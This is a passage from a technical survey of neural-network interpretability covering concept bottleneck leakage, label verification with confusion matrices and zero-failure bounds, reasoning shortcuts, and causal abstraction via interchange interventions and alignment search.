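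A model that passed only binary concepts to its final layer scored 1.0%, as it should, and so did the paper's own model, which also uses binary concepts. A third model, which treats the concepts as correlated, scored 5.0%. The label-free model, in which a language model proposes the concepts and CLIP scores them, scored 65.3%, about the same as the 64.8% it had scored with the real annotations.

This shows that the label-free model's accuracy doesn't require its 892 concepts to mean anything, but the model might still use their meanings when the annotations are right. The paper also tested this by setting concepts to their true values in models trained on unshuffled annotations. The binary model's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 75.1% when every concept was correct. The label-free model's accuracy fell to 61.2% after 50 concepts were set and kept falling as more were set, so the model was relying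 on something other than the concepts' true values.

### When correcting a concept makes the answer worse

Concept bottleneck models are attractive in practice mainly because people can correct them. On the robot benchmark, a standard model with well-chosen concepts was right 84.5% of the time on its own and 92.0% of the time after Skirzyński and colleagues set its uncertain concepts to their true values. An ordinary network without concepts was right 88% of the time.

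Because of leakage, correcting a component's value can make the model's output worse. Suppose an engineer looks at the car's second image, sees the pedestrian on the pavement, and confirms "pedestrian" by setting it to 1. P(stop) jumps from 0.05 to 0.998, and the car stops for someone who is not in its way. The engineer was right that the image contained a pedestrian, and the extractor's value was already closer to 1 than to 0, but setting it to exactly 1 erased the decimals that encoded where the pedestrian was.

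To test for this effect, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced models' concept answers with the same answers rounded to yes or no. Rounding did not change any answer from yes to no or the reverse, so any loss of accuracy had to come from losing the extra information. With concepts written by a language model, the label-free model lost 7.8 points of accuracy on the robots whose values were replaced, and the same 7.8 points when the researchers supplied the true values instead. The standard model with well-chosen concepts lost no accuracy when given its own rounded answers and gained 25.4 points when given the true values. Its final layer had learned from true concept values, so it did not depend on the extra information in unrounded answers.

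The same contrast appeared on real images. On skin lesions annotated by clinicians, correcting every concept raised a standard model's accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%. A label-free model fell from 69.7% to 60.0% after two corrections and ended at 68.8% once every concept was corrected. On 25 bird species, correcting every concept raised the standard model from 39.6% to 70.6% and lowered the label-free model from 84.8% to 44.5%. The bird results come from one training run, but the gap is very large. They also illustrate a dilemma for designers, because the model that people could usefully correct was much less accurate before any corrections.

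Even without leakage, how much a correction helps depends on the person or program that makes it. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert with a language model, each right about 80% of the time. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the language model's achieved only 11%. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on whether a robot had knees, the concept the extractor also got wrong most often.

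### What the remedies cost

The most obvious remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before the final layer uses it. The car's 0.81 and 0.93 would both become 1, removing the difference between them. For any given extractor, the rounded value can't carry more information about the answer than the original. Sinha and Zhang nevertheless report that binary concepts leak significantly more than continuous ones, and credit this to Mahinpei and colleagues. This looks like a slip, since Espinosa Zarlenga cites the same 2021 paper for leakage through continuous values, and the shuffled-annotation test is also evidence against the claim.

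Binary concepts can still leak information, but only if some of their values are wrong. For example, an extractor could report "no pedestrian" for everyone on the pavement. People can detect such errors by comparing its answers with the annotations, but this check can miss leakage through continuous values, which can occur even when every rounded answer is right.

How much accuracy is lost by rounding depends on how much information the concepts carry about the task. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, binary concepts lowered accuracy from 67.5% to 67.3% on birds and from 39.3% to 38.0% on CIFAR-100. The paper's own model scored higher than both, with 72.4% on birds and 40.0% on CIFAR-100. It learns which concepts tend to occur together, so correcting one concept also updates the others. Five corrections raised its accuracy on birds to 96.9%, and the ordinary binary model's to 76.8%.

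But those concepts were fairly informative. Almudévar and colleagues also tested models on identifying an object's shape, using concepts that revealed little about it. A standard model was right 99.9% of the time, while two models that computed the answer from binary concepts were right 24.2% of the time. Nearly all of the standard model's accuracy therefore seems to have come from leakage.

Almudévar and colleagues propose an information bottleneck instead, which adds a penalty to the loss for anything in a component's value that its true concept can't predict. For a yes/no concept, the target value is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. When the concept is present, the penalty is γ(*z* − 3)²/2, where *z* is the component's value before conversion to a probability and γ is a weight the designers choose. This pushes the value towards 3 for every pedestrian, wherever they are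 standing. The network also adds random noise to each value, which makes small remaining differences hard to detect.

With a high γ, this removed all the measured leakage in the shape task, but accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. On birds, leakage (the share of uncertainty removed about unlisted attributes) fell from 3.8% to 2.4%, and task accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%. On CIFAR-10, a simpler set of photographs, leakage fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%, while accuracy fell by more than three points. Concept accuracy stayed nearly the same throughout, so checking the models against the annotations alone would not have shown which ones leaked.

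Designers can add a side channel, a set of unlabelled components that the final layer uses alongside the labelled ones. The labelled components then no longer need to carry information their labels leave out. Accuracy need not fall, but part of the answer now comes from unlabelled components, and the final layer may largely ignore the labelled ones. Espinosa Zarlenga counts side channels as a form of leakage rather than a fix for it.

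### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers are wrong to treat leakage as a defect to eliminate. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because annotations are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A model without a concept for "scales" will have difficulty recognising reptiles accurately if it may use only the concepts on its list. User studies suggest that people are unwilling to give up much accuracy for interpretability, so designers should let the model use information outside the listed concepts and control where that information goes.

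The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation must split into a part *C̄*ᵢ that a correction changes and a residual part *R*ᵢ that it leaves alone. If *R* stands for all the residuals together and *X* for the image, the first condition, sufficiency, is

I(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ I(*Y*; *X* | *C*).

This means that the residuals contain everything in the image that matters for the answer and is missing from the concepts. The other condition, localisation, is

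I(*Y*; *C̄*ᵢ | *R*ᵢ, *Ĉ*₋ᵢ) ≈ I(*Y*; *C*ᵢ | *C*₋ᵢ),

where the subscript −*i* means all the concepts except *i*. It requires that the part a person can correct contributes as much about the answer as the true concept would. In the car, "pedestrian" would indicate only whether there was a pedestrian, and a separate component would carry the position.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term that penalises the mistakes a model makes when all its concepts are set to their true values. Under some idealised assumptions, minimising this term is equivalent to maximising sufficiency. No such proof exists for localisation, but Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it tends to follow because training favours simple solutions, and the simplest way to use a corrected concept is to read it where the correction was made.

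The main experiment used bird photographs with only 22 annotated concepts and 500 unlabelled components as a side channel. The resulting model was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for a model with almost no leakage, and the two predicted the concepts about equally well. Corrections still improved its answers. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five components with the largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two training runs of the non-leaky model did. Without the extra loss term, they shared only 2.0.

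These results are good evidence that a model with leakage can still be corrected. The robot benchmark gives some support too. When the concept list didn't cover every foot shape, the concept embedding model was 85.8% accurate before corrections, against 77.6% for the standard model. But the extra information wasn't always usable. A simple classifier trained on the model's embeddings for unfamiliar feet told pointed from flat ones 99% of the time, yet the final layer made little use of this because it had been trained on other shapes.

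The argument about interpretability is less convincing. A non-leaky model's answer depends only on its concepts, so even if the concept list is incomplete and the answer is wrong, a person who reads the concepts can work out why the model gave it. In that sense the model can fully explain its predictions, although Espinosa Zarlenga says it can't and that critics have not defined the interpretability that leakage supposedly destroys. With the leaky car, the engineer sees "pedestrian: yes" in two records, but the car stopped in one case and drove on in the other. The overlap in weights doesn't remove this worry, because hundreds of small weights on unlabelled components can together outweigh five large ones. Most of the 26 extra points of accuracy must have come from outside the 22 concepts.

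Later work also weakened the claim about corrections. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two conditions don't guarantee that a correction helps. It constructs cases in which localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, but correcting a concept increases the error by an arbitrarily large amount.

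Correcting a concept can introduce an error, because the correction leaves the residual unchanged and the final layer learned to use the two together. Suppose a car sets how hard it brakes by adding the values of "pedestrian" and an unlabelled component. The extractor misses people with umbrellas, so "pedestrian" is 0 for them, but the unlabelled component is 1 when there is an umbrella. The total is 1, as it should be. If an engineer corrects "pedestrian" to 1, the total becomes 2 and the car brakes twice as hard as it should.

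Verghese and colleagues also point out that people rarely correct every concept, the only case the extra loss term covers. They trained models on 80 lists of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With the extra term, correcting every concept reduced the average loss slightly. But in 91% of the orders, the loss rose above its uncorrected level at some point during the corrections.

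Their remedy is another penalty, which applies during training whenever correcting one more concept increases the loss. With this penalty, fewer correction orders passed through a stage at which the corrections so far had made the answers worse, though 51% still did. The average worst increase in loss fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004, so the remaining harm was small on average. Task accuracy stayed at about 78%.

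## Checking labels against examples after training

Whether anyone can verify a label after training depends on what "verify" means. Critics of labelled systems sometimes conclude that nobody can, because labels can go wrong in several ways.

### What "cannot be verified" can mean

When training ends, there are often no annotations to compare the component with, but people can still make them with some effort. For example, someone can look at a few hundred dashboard images and write down which ones show a pedestrian.

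Bembenek and Murray (2024), in *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers*, argue that for some rules no observer can be certain that a system's concept values are right, even if the observer knows the correct task answers. In their example, the XOR task, flipping both bits leaves the answer unchanged. The result assumes that nobody has any other information about the true bits, so it does not rule out checking the concept values against annotations.

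The claim may instead mean that a check covers only the sampled inputs. This is true of every check, but if the sample contains no errors, statistics can still be used to calculate an upper limit on the error rate.

No finite set of checks can settle how a component will respond to new kinds of input. A component that responds to pedestrians and one that responds to upright moving shapes could agree on every test image but differ on a person in a wheelchair, if the test images didn't include one. Smoke detectors and blood tests have the same limitation, and people respond by testing them again under new conditions.

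None of this is specific to labelled components, which fits Wentworth's argument in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. But a label saves some work before the check, because it gives the tester a hypothesis. Someone who starts with an unnamed neuron first has to guess what it might respond to.

### Comparing a component with annotations

The direct check is to annotate some images that the system did not train on, run the extractor on them and count the results in a confusion matrix. The matrix has a row for each true value and a column for each reported value, so correct reports lie on the diagonal.

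Suppose the car's designers annotate 300 images, of which 100 show only a red light, 100 show only a pedestrian and 100 show neither. An extractor that swaps the two concepts is right only on the images that show neither, so its accuracy is 33%. An extractor that reports "red light" for both concepts is right 67% of the time, although it no longer distinguishes pedestrians from red lights and the swapping extractor still does. The designers can't see this difference in the accuracy figures, but they can see it in the confusion matrix, where the swapping extractor's red-light and pedestrian images are in separate columns and the merging extractor's are in the same one.

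Accuracy is also misleading for rare concepts. If 2% of images show a pedestrian, a component that never turns on is 98% accurate. This is one reason researchers often report F1 scores instead.

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, also measured concept collapse, the extent to which an extractor merges different concepts. If there are *m* possible values and the extractor reports *p* of them at least once, then

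collapse = 1 − *p*/*m*.

In the example, the swapped extractor still reports all three values, so its collapse is 0. The merging extractor reports two of the three, so its collapse is 0.33.

The experiments tested several kinds of model on digit sums, patterns of coloured shapes and computer-generated driving scenes. The table gives F1 scores for the task answers and the concepts.

| Task | System | Task answers | Concepts | Collapse |
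|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of even pairs and odd pairs | DeepProbLog | 94 | 6 | 0.61 |
| Sums of even pairs and odd pairs | Logic Tensor Networks | 66 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Sums of even pairs and odd pairs | Concept bottleneck model | 89 | 44 | 0.09 |
| Patterns of shapes | DeepProbLog | 87 | 25 | 0.69 |
| Patterns of shapes | Logic Tensor Networks | 77 | 35 | 0.00 |
| Patterns of shapes | Concept bottleneck model | 36 | 59 | 0.00 |
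| Driving scenes | DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 | 0.86 |
| Driving scenes | Logic Tensor Networks | 82 | 46 | 0.81 |
| Driving scenes | Concept bottleneck model | 60 | 61 | 0.68 |

High collapse is a clear warning that the labels may be wrong. On the digit sums, DeepProbLog got nearly all the answers right while using only about 39% of the available values. But low collapse is weak evidence that labels are correct. On the patterns of shapes, Logic Tensor Networks had no collapse and a concept score of only 35. A network that consistently swaps two values shows no collapse, and a value counts as used even if the network reports it only once.

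The bottleneck models had the best concept scores on all three tasks, but none scored above 61. They did better than the other models because they received some annotations during training, such as 100 examples covering four of the ten digits.

### How much a clean sample can establish

Suppose a component matches the annotations on all *n* images in a sample, and each image is an independent draw from the same source. If the component's true error rate were *p*, the probability of seeing no errors would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound *U* is the error rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

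(1 − *U*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *U* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

For 300 images with no errors, *U* is 0.99%. If the component were wrong on 1% of such images, it would get all 300 right less than 5% of the time. With three errors in 300, the bound rises to about 2.6%.

This kind of test is routine in mechanical and electrical engineering, according to *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024). In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the same mathematics to tests that try to draw harmful outputs from AI models. She calculates that 299 clean trials are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%, but ruling out 0.1% takes about 2,995. A test of ordinary size therefore gives little information about rare failures. In one of Kaur's examples, a model fails either 0.1% or 0.05% of the time, and 520 clean trials multiply the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77.

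The sample also has to contain enough of the cases that matter. If 2% of images show a pedestrian, a random sample of 300 will include about six. A component that detects all six could still miss up to 39% of pedestrians, by the same formula. To bound the rate of missed pedestrians at 1%, the designers need about 300 images of pedestrians.

Those images must also be independent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns that testers who treat invoices built on one supplier's template as separate trials can seriously understate their uncertainty. Treating three hundred frames from one drive past the same few people as separate trials would cause the same problem.

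Testing several components needs a larger sample, because 95% confidence in each of 21 bounds does not give 95% confidence that all 21 hold. The designers can divide the permitted 5% risk equally among the components, which raises the number of clean cases needed for each from 299 to about 600. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, divided the risk this way among 315 tests. It needed 171 error-free examples to certify an error rate of at most 5%, compared with 59 for a single test.

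All these bounds apply only to inputs from the same source as the sample. A bound computed from three hundred clean images from a sunny city, for example, doesn't limit the error rate in snow. *ShiftGuard* states that its bounds give no guarantee if the inputs can change arbitrarily.

### More combinations than images

A set of *k* yes/no concepts has 2ᵏ possible combinations. The car's three concepts make eight, and designers can easily test each one. The real driving images in BDD-OIA have 21 concepts, which make 2,097,152 combinations, but the test set has only 4,572 images. Even if every image showed a different combination, the set would cover about 0.2% of them. Some combinations can't occur, since a light can't be red and green at once, but excluding them would still leave too many for the test set to cover.

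The 1% bound holds however many concepts there are, because it describes an average over images like those in the sample. But a component can meet the bound and still fail every time a particular combination of concepts appears. If that combination appears in one image in a thousand, a component that always gets it wrong has a 74% chance of passing a test on 300 random images. This may not matter until the designers move the extractor to a vehicle that encounters the combination every day.

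Designers can reduce the gap by choosing test images deliberately. Twenty-one concepts form 210 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of present and absent, so a test set that covers every pair needs only 840 combinations, many of which can appear in the same image. Such a set would reveal that "pedestrian" fails whenever a red light is also present, but it could miss a failure that depends on three concepts together.

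Another option is to generate the images. For their driving scenes, Bortolotti and colleagues choose the concept values first and then render a 3D scene to match, so the true values are known without annotation. Rare combinations are also no harder to produce than common ones. However, a component may respond correctly to rendered pedestrians but not to real ones.

### Training several models and comparing them

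Designers can look for ambiguous labels without annotating anything by training several models separately and comparing their concept values. If the rule and the data allow a label to have several meanings, the models may learn different ones, and the comparison will show where they differ.

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, turned this idea into a method. BEARS trains a group of concept extractors one after another. Each new extractor *t* maximises

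log-likelihood of the task answers + γ₁ · KL(*p*ₜ ‖ average of *p*₁ to *p*ₜ) + γ₂ · H(*p*ₜ).

Here *p*ₜ is the probability distribution that extractor *t* assigns to the concepts. KL measures how far this distribution is from the group's average, H measures how uncertain it is, and the designers choose the weights γ₁ and γ₂. Training therefore rewards the extractor for giving the right answers using concept values that differ from those of the earlier extractors.

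In the car, one extractor might report both pedestrians and red lights as "red light", while another reports both as "pedestrian". Averaging the two extractors gives each concept a probability of 0.5, which correctly reflects that the task answers don't distinguish between them. Both extractors recognise green lights, so the average is still confident about those. The average answer is also still right, because each extractor's answer is right.

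Marconato and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On sums of the digits 0 to 4, BEARS reduced DeepProbLog's calibration error for concepts from 69% to 37%. The training pairs determined the meaning of only the digit 0, and BEARS was uncertain about the others. On the BDD-OIA driving images, the error fell from 84% to 58%, which is still large. Groups of five to ten extractors were enough for these results, though each additional extractor requires more computation to train.

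The disagreements also show where annotations would be most useful. On a task with coloured shapes, the researchers started with ten annotated red squares and then requested annotations for the objects the model was least certain about. With BEARS, 50 requests raised concept accuracy above 90%. Choosing objects at random, or by DeepProbLog's own uncertainty, left it at around 75%.

Disagreement between models is good evidence that the training data have not fixed a concept's meaning, but agreement is much weaker evidence that they have, because models with the same design and data can all learn the same shortcut. A group of models trained separately, without the reward for differing over concepts, reduced the calibration error on the digits only from 69% to 64%. The three-pair addition task that Marconato and colleagues tested in 2023 had only one shortcut, so the ten models trained on it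 with Semantic Loss might well have agreed on the same wrong concepts.

### Changing the rule

Another check keeps the extractor and replaces the rule. Bembenek and Murray call a system "symbol correct" on an input if the concept values it passes to the rule are true. If it is, any other correct rule that uses the same concepts will also give the right answer on that input, without more training.

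Their example is a system that adds two handwritten digits. Suppose it receives a 3 and a 5 and reads both as 4. The answer, 8, is right, but the system's explanation is "4 + 4 = 8". If the designers replace addition with subtraction, the system answers 0 instead of −2, which exposes the error.

For this pair of rules, a system that passes both tests using the same readings has read both digits correctly in the tested images. If the sum is *s* and the difference is *d*, the digits must be (*s* + *d*)/2 and (*s* − *d*)/2.

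Changing the rule can expose the error only if the new rule treats the confused values differently. An extractor that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gets the right answers on an XOR task, and it still does if the designers replace XOR with its opposite, "the bits are equal". If they use AND instead, the extractor reads two zeros as two ones, and the answer is 1 when it should be 0.

The ambulance's emergency rule separates red lights from pedestrians, because it lets the vehicle pass the lights but not the people. Bortolotti and colleagues tested such a rule on their generated driving scenes. DeepProbLog's score for its answers fell from 80 to 62, and that of Logic Tensor Networks fell from 82 to 72. Their concept scores were similar, at 49 and 46, so the size of the drop is only a rough guide to how many concepts are wrong, since it reflects only the errors that matter to the new rule.

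Changing the rule doesn't always save annotation work, because someone has to know the right answers under the new rule. The most revealing rule for the label "pedestrian" would be "answer yes if there is a pedestrian", and its right answers are concept annotations. The method is most useful when a second task with recorded answers already exists, or when the answers are easier to collect than concept annotations.

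### Repairing a wrong label by renaming

When a check shows that a label is wrong, the easiest repair is to change the label. If "red light" and "pedestrian" have been cleanly swapped, the designers can exchange the two names and connect any new rule to the corrected variables. They can repair a flipped bit by reading 0 as 1 and 1 as 0. If an extractor has shuffled the ten digits consistently, one annotated image of each digit is enough to find the right names, but confirming that the shuffle is consistent takes a larger sample.

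Renaming can't separate concepts that the extractor has merged. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) gives the example of a network that labels every pair of digits adding up to 10 as 8 and 2. However the designers rename "8" and "2", a 3 and a 7 will still get the same labels as two 5s, so at least one pair will be labelled wrongly.

A swap that happens only under some conditions is also hard to repair. If the extractor confuses pedestrians with red lights at night but not by day, exchanging the names corrects the labels for night images but makes them wrong for daytime ones. The designers would need a separate set of names for each condition, and would have to know which condition applied.

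Few of the possible shortcuts can be fixed by renaming the variables. Of the 823,543 remappings that preserve the car's answers, only 7! = 5,040 keep all eight combinations distinct, so that a lookup table could recover the true values. Only six of these, including the intended one, have each variable track a single concept or its opposite. These counts don't show how often training produces each kind, but the high collapse on the generated driving scenes suggests that training often merges combinations.

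The lost distinction may still exist elsewhere in the network. An earlier layer could respond differently to pedestrians and red lights even if the final concept values are identical. But the designers need annotated examples to train a new component to read that difference. They can also retrain the extractor with examples that separate the merged concepts. For handwritten digits, *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* argues that a single annotated image of each digit can be enough for the network to learn the intended interpretation.

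## Checking by intervention whether a component plays its labelled role

Comparing a component with annotations shows what it responds to, but not whether the network uses it. A component labelled "pedestrian" could match the annotations on every image even if it has no effect on when the car stops. This can happen whenever later layers can compute the output without the labelled components, as in a concept model with a side channel. An engineer who reads "pedestrian: yes" and reports that the car stopped for a pedestrian may then be wrong about why it stopped, even if a pedestrian was there. The driving system with a fixed rule doesn't have this problem, because the rule computes its answer from only the three variables.

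Researchers test whether a component plays its labelled role by replacing its activation with a different one and checking whether the output changes as it should if the label is correct.

### A sum that the network computes and ignores

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give a very small example of a component that matches its label but does nothing. The network takes three digits, *x*, *y* and *z*, and outputs their sum. Its middle layer has three units:

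*h*₁ = *x* + *y*, *h*₂ = *x* + *y* + *z*, *h*₃ = *z*.

The output is 0 × *h*₁ + 1 × *h*₂ + 0 × *h*₃.

The value of *h*₁, labelled "sum of the first two", matches the true sum of the first two digits on all 1,000 possible inputs. But the output depends only on *h*₂, so deleting *h*₁ would not change any answer. The match therefore doesn't show that the network adds the first two digits and then adds the third.

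The zero weight is easy to see in a network this small. Large networks are harder to check because many components carry information about the same concept, and the weights don't make clear which of them affect the answer.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a way to test a claim like "the network adds the first two digits first." Researchers write the claim as a symbolic model, which is a small program with named variables. Here the program computes *S* = *x* + *y* and then outputs *S* + *z*. They also choose an alignment, which assigns each variable to a component of the network. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the program always has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change to its component.

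The computer scientists Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern developed this definition for causal models in general, and Geiger and colleagues applied it to neural networks. The program also has to be simpler than the network for the result to be useful. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit in a network counts as an interpretation of itself.

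The standard change is an interchange intervention. The tester runs the network on one input, called the source, and records the component's activation. The tester then runs the network on another input, called the base, and replaces the component's activation with the recorded one. Because the recorded activation comes from a real input, the tester doesn't have to guess which activation represents which value.

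Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). Without intervention, the base gives 6. In the program, *S* is 9 for the source, so moving that value into the base gives 9 + 3 = 12. If the component labelled "sum of the first two" plays that role, the network should also output 12 after the swap.

The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two outputs agree. For *n* inputs it is

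(1/*n*²) × Σ over *b* and *s* of 1[program's output after the swap = network's output after the swap],

where *b* is the base and *s* the source. The adder has 1,000 inputs and therefore a million ordered pairs. The table gives the result for three components that someone might label "sum of the first two".

| What the component does | Output after the swap | Accuracy over all pairs |
|---|---|---|
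| Carries *x* + *y*, and the output adds *z* to it | 12 | 100% |
| Carries *x* + *y*, but the output ignores it (*h*₁) | 6 | 6.7% |
| Carries *x* + *y* + *z*, and the output copies it (*h*₂) | 15 | 10% |

The ignored component still scores 6.7% because the first two digits sometimes have the same sum in the base and the source, in which case the swap should change nothing. The component that carries all three digits scores 10% because the base and the source have the same third digit in one pair out of ten.

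Such lucky matches are much more common when there are only a few possible outputs. Geiger and colleagues therefore give special attention to "impactful pairs", for which, according to the program, the swap should change the output. A component that has no effect on the output fails on all of these pairs.

### Swaps in a language model

The same paper tested BERT, an early language model, on artificial sentence pairs such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". The model had to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A logic program can solve the task by comparing matching phrases, for example to see whether one noun phrase is more specific than the other, and combining the results. BERT was right on 88.5% of the test pairs, compared with 46.3% for an older kind of network. The researchers wanted to know whether BERT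 did better because it had learned something like the program.

For each phrase and each candidate location in the network, they ran all million swaps among 1,000 examples. No location matched the program every time, so they looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap matched. For almost every type of phrase, they found a substantial set in BERT and a much smaller one in the older network.

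They also trained probes to read the relation between the two object phrases without their quantifiers, such as "bread" in both "no bread" and "some bread". The probes succeeded at nearly every location they tried, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few. Most of the locations where probes succeeded were therefore poor candidates for the label.

This is good evidence that BERT partly followed the program, but the researchers identified each set by seeing which swaps succeeded, so an engineer with a new sentence would not know whether it belonged to the set. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) addresses the same difficulty by combining several programs when no single one is entirely faithful to the network.

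### Training a network to pass the test

Designers who can still change the network don't have to search it for a component that plays the right role. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned the test into a training method called interchange intervention training. The designers choose a program and decide in advance which component should hold each variable. During training they perform swaps, use the program to work out the right output after each one, and add this term to the loss:

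Σ over *b* and *s* of Loss(program's output after the swap, network's output after the swap).

If this loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the program is a causal abstraction of the network. The loss can be above zero even when the program is a causal abstraction, because the network can give the right output after every swap without assigning it a probability of 1.

A network that computes "A and B" shows what the training corrects. With 1 for true and 0 for false, its two components are

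*v*₁ = 0.45A + 0.05B and *v*₂ = 0.05A + 0.5B,

and it outputs "true" when *v*₁ + *v*₂ is above 1. It gets all four possible inputs right. The designers want *v*₁ to hold the value of A and *v*₂ the value of B. Suppose A is false and B is true in the base, and the reverse in the source. Moving *v*₁ from the source into the base should make both values true, but the sum is only 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network outputs "false".

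However, *v*₁ also depends slightly on B, and the network relies on that extra 0.05. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail for this reason, so accuracy is 81.25%. A single training step on one of the failed swaps raised accuracy to 100% without changing any of the network's ordinary answers.

The researchers then tried the method on larger tasks. In one, the input was a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determined which of the other three was the right answer. The test images included some digits in positions where they never appeared during training. The researchers aligned each quarter of an early layer with the digit in that quarter of the image. They also swapped activations between quarters of the layer, since all four hold the same kind of value.

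| Training method | Right answers on test images (%) | Matching swaps on test images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0 | 20.6 |
| Standard, with digit annotations | 0.0 | 20.5 |
| Standard, with extra images made by swapping quarters | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Intervention training | 93.9 | 94.9 |
| Intervention training, with digit annotations | 96.0 | 96.6 |
| Intervention training, without swaps between quarters | 0.1 | 16.9 |

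Every method got at least 99% of the training images right. Training the network to predict the annotated digits from each quarter made no difference on its own, so a component can have good annotations and still not play its intended role on new inputs.

But the table also suggests that intervention training may have worked because swaps between quarters gave the network familiar digits in unfamiliar positions. Without those swaps, the method failed almost completely. The extra images also put familiar digits in unfamiliar positions, and they achieved nearly the same result without any intervention on the network's components.

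The sentence task gives clearer evidence that the interventions matter. Extra examples were enough for BERT to answer perfectly, but its swap accuracy stayed very low. With intervention training on a component in the middle or later layers, task accuracy and swap accuracy were both close to 100%. Two networks can therefore do the task equally well even if only one works the way the program describes.

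The method was less successful on a third task, in which a network had to follow commands in a grid world. Intervention training raised the share of perfect action sequences from 41.7% to 65.7% for commands with unfamiliar combinations involving size, but only from 0% to 0.3% for routes in an unfamiliar direction. For those routes, 5.2% of swaps gave the predicted result.

Other researchers have since put the method to new uses. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* reports that a swap objective improved distillation, in which a small language model learns to imitate a larger one. It also reports that "causal proxy models", which are trained with the method to represent concepts in chosen components, achieved the best results on CEBaB, a benchmark for explanation methods. The software library *pyvene* (2024) supports the training, and *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable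 Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses it to predict glucose levels in people with type 1 diabetes. The glucose paper warns that results can depend on which component is assigned to which variable.

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out that in all this work, researchers have to supply the program themselves. That rules out many tasks people want neural networks for, but not the driving task, because the car's designers have already written the rule.

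### Maps powerful enough to align anything

When nobody has chosen the components in advance, researchers have to search for them. A variable may also be spread over many neurons that hold other variables too. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, extended the theory to cover such overlaps. The usual search method is distributed alignment search, which looks for directions in activation space instead of single neurons. If the columns of a matrix *R* are *k* directions at right angles, each of length 1, a swap along them replaces the base's activations *h*_b with

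*h*_b + *RR*ᵀ(*h*_s − *h*_b),

where *h*_s are the source's activations. Everything at right angles to the chosen directions stays the same. Gradient descent adjusts *R*, with the network itself frozen, until the swaps produce the outputs the program predicts. The method is still in wide use. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used it to study how Meta's language model Llama reasons about concepts that run in cycles, and concluded that the model uses ordinary base-10 addition.

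The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require straight directions, and some networks seem to store information in more complicated ways. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the map can take any reversible form. They proved that some map will then align any program with any network, with every swap matching, under five assumptions:

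- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the program's variables.
- The network solves the task.

A sufficiently powerful map can pass the test by doing the program's computation itself. Every input produces distinct activations, so the map can in effect identify the input from them and calculate what the program's variables should be. After the swap, the map has to find activations that make the network give the predicted answer, and the third assumption guarantees that these exist. The match then reveals very little about how the network normally reaches its answers.

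The researchers also showed that such maps can be learned in practice, using Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Each input introduced two people and said that one of them gave something to someone, and the model had to name the recipient. The program had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task. But a flexible map could also align the program with the smaller models, and with models whose weights were still random. For these untrained models, the alignment was 100% accurate at every size.

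This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. An untrained model has not learned any procedure for identifying the recipient, so a perfect score can't be evidence that it follows one.

The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, such as those in distributed alignment search. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after full training, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. Their accuracy therefore seems much more likely to reflect something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. A linear map may also miss a concept that the network stores in a non-linear way.

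Another reply is to test the map on swaps unlike those it learned from. When the researchers trained the map on one set of names and tested it on a completely different set, its accuracy was low. Ordinary held-out data were not enough, because the perfect scores for untrained models also came from examples the map had not seen. The test examples have to differ from the training examples in a way that a map can't handle by memorising, such as by using new names.

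A large number of swaps can also make a result look more certain than it is. In a million swaps made from 1,000 inputs, each input appears about 2,000 times, so the swaps are not independent trials. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives intervention scores statistical guarantees that hold no matter when the tester stops.

### Linear maps that join unrelated directions

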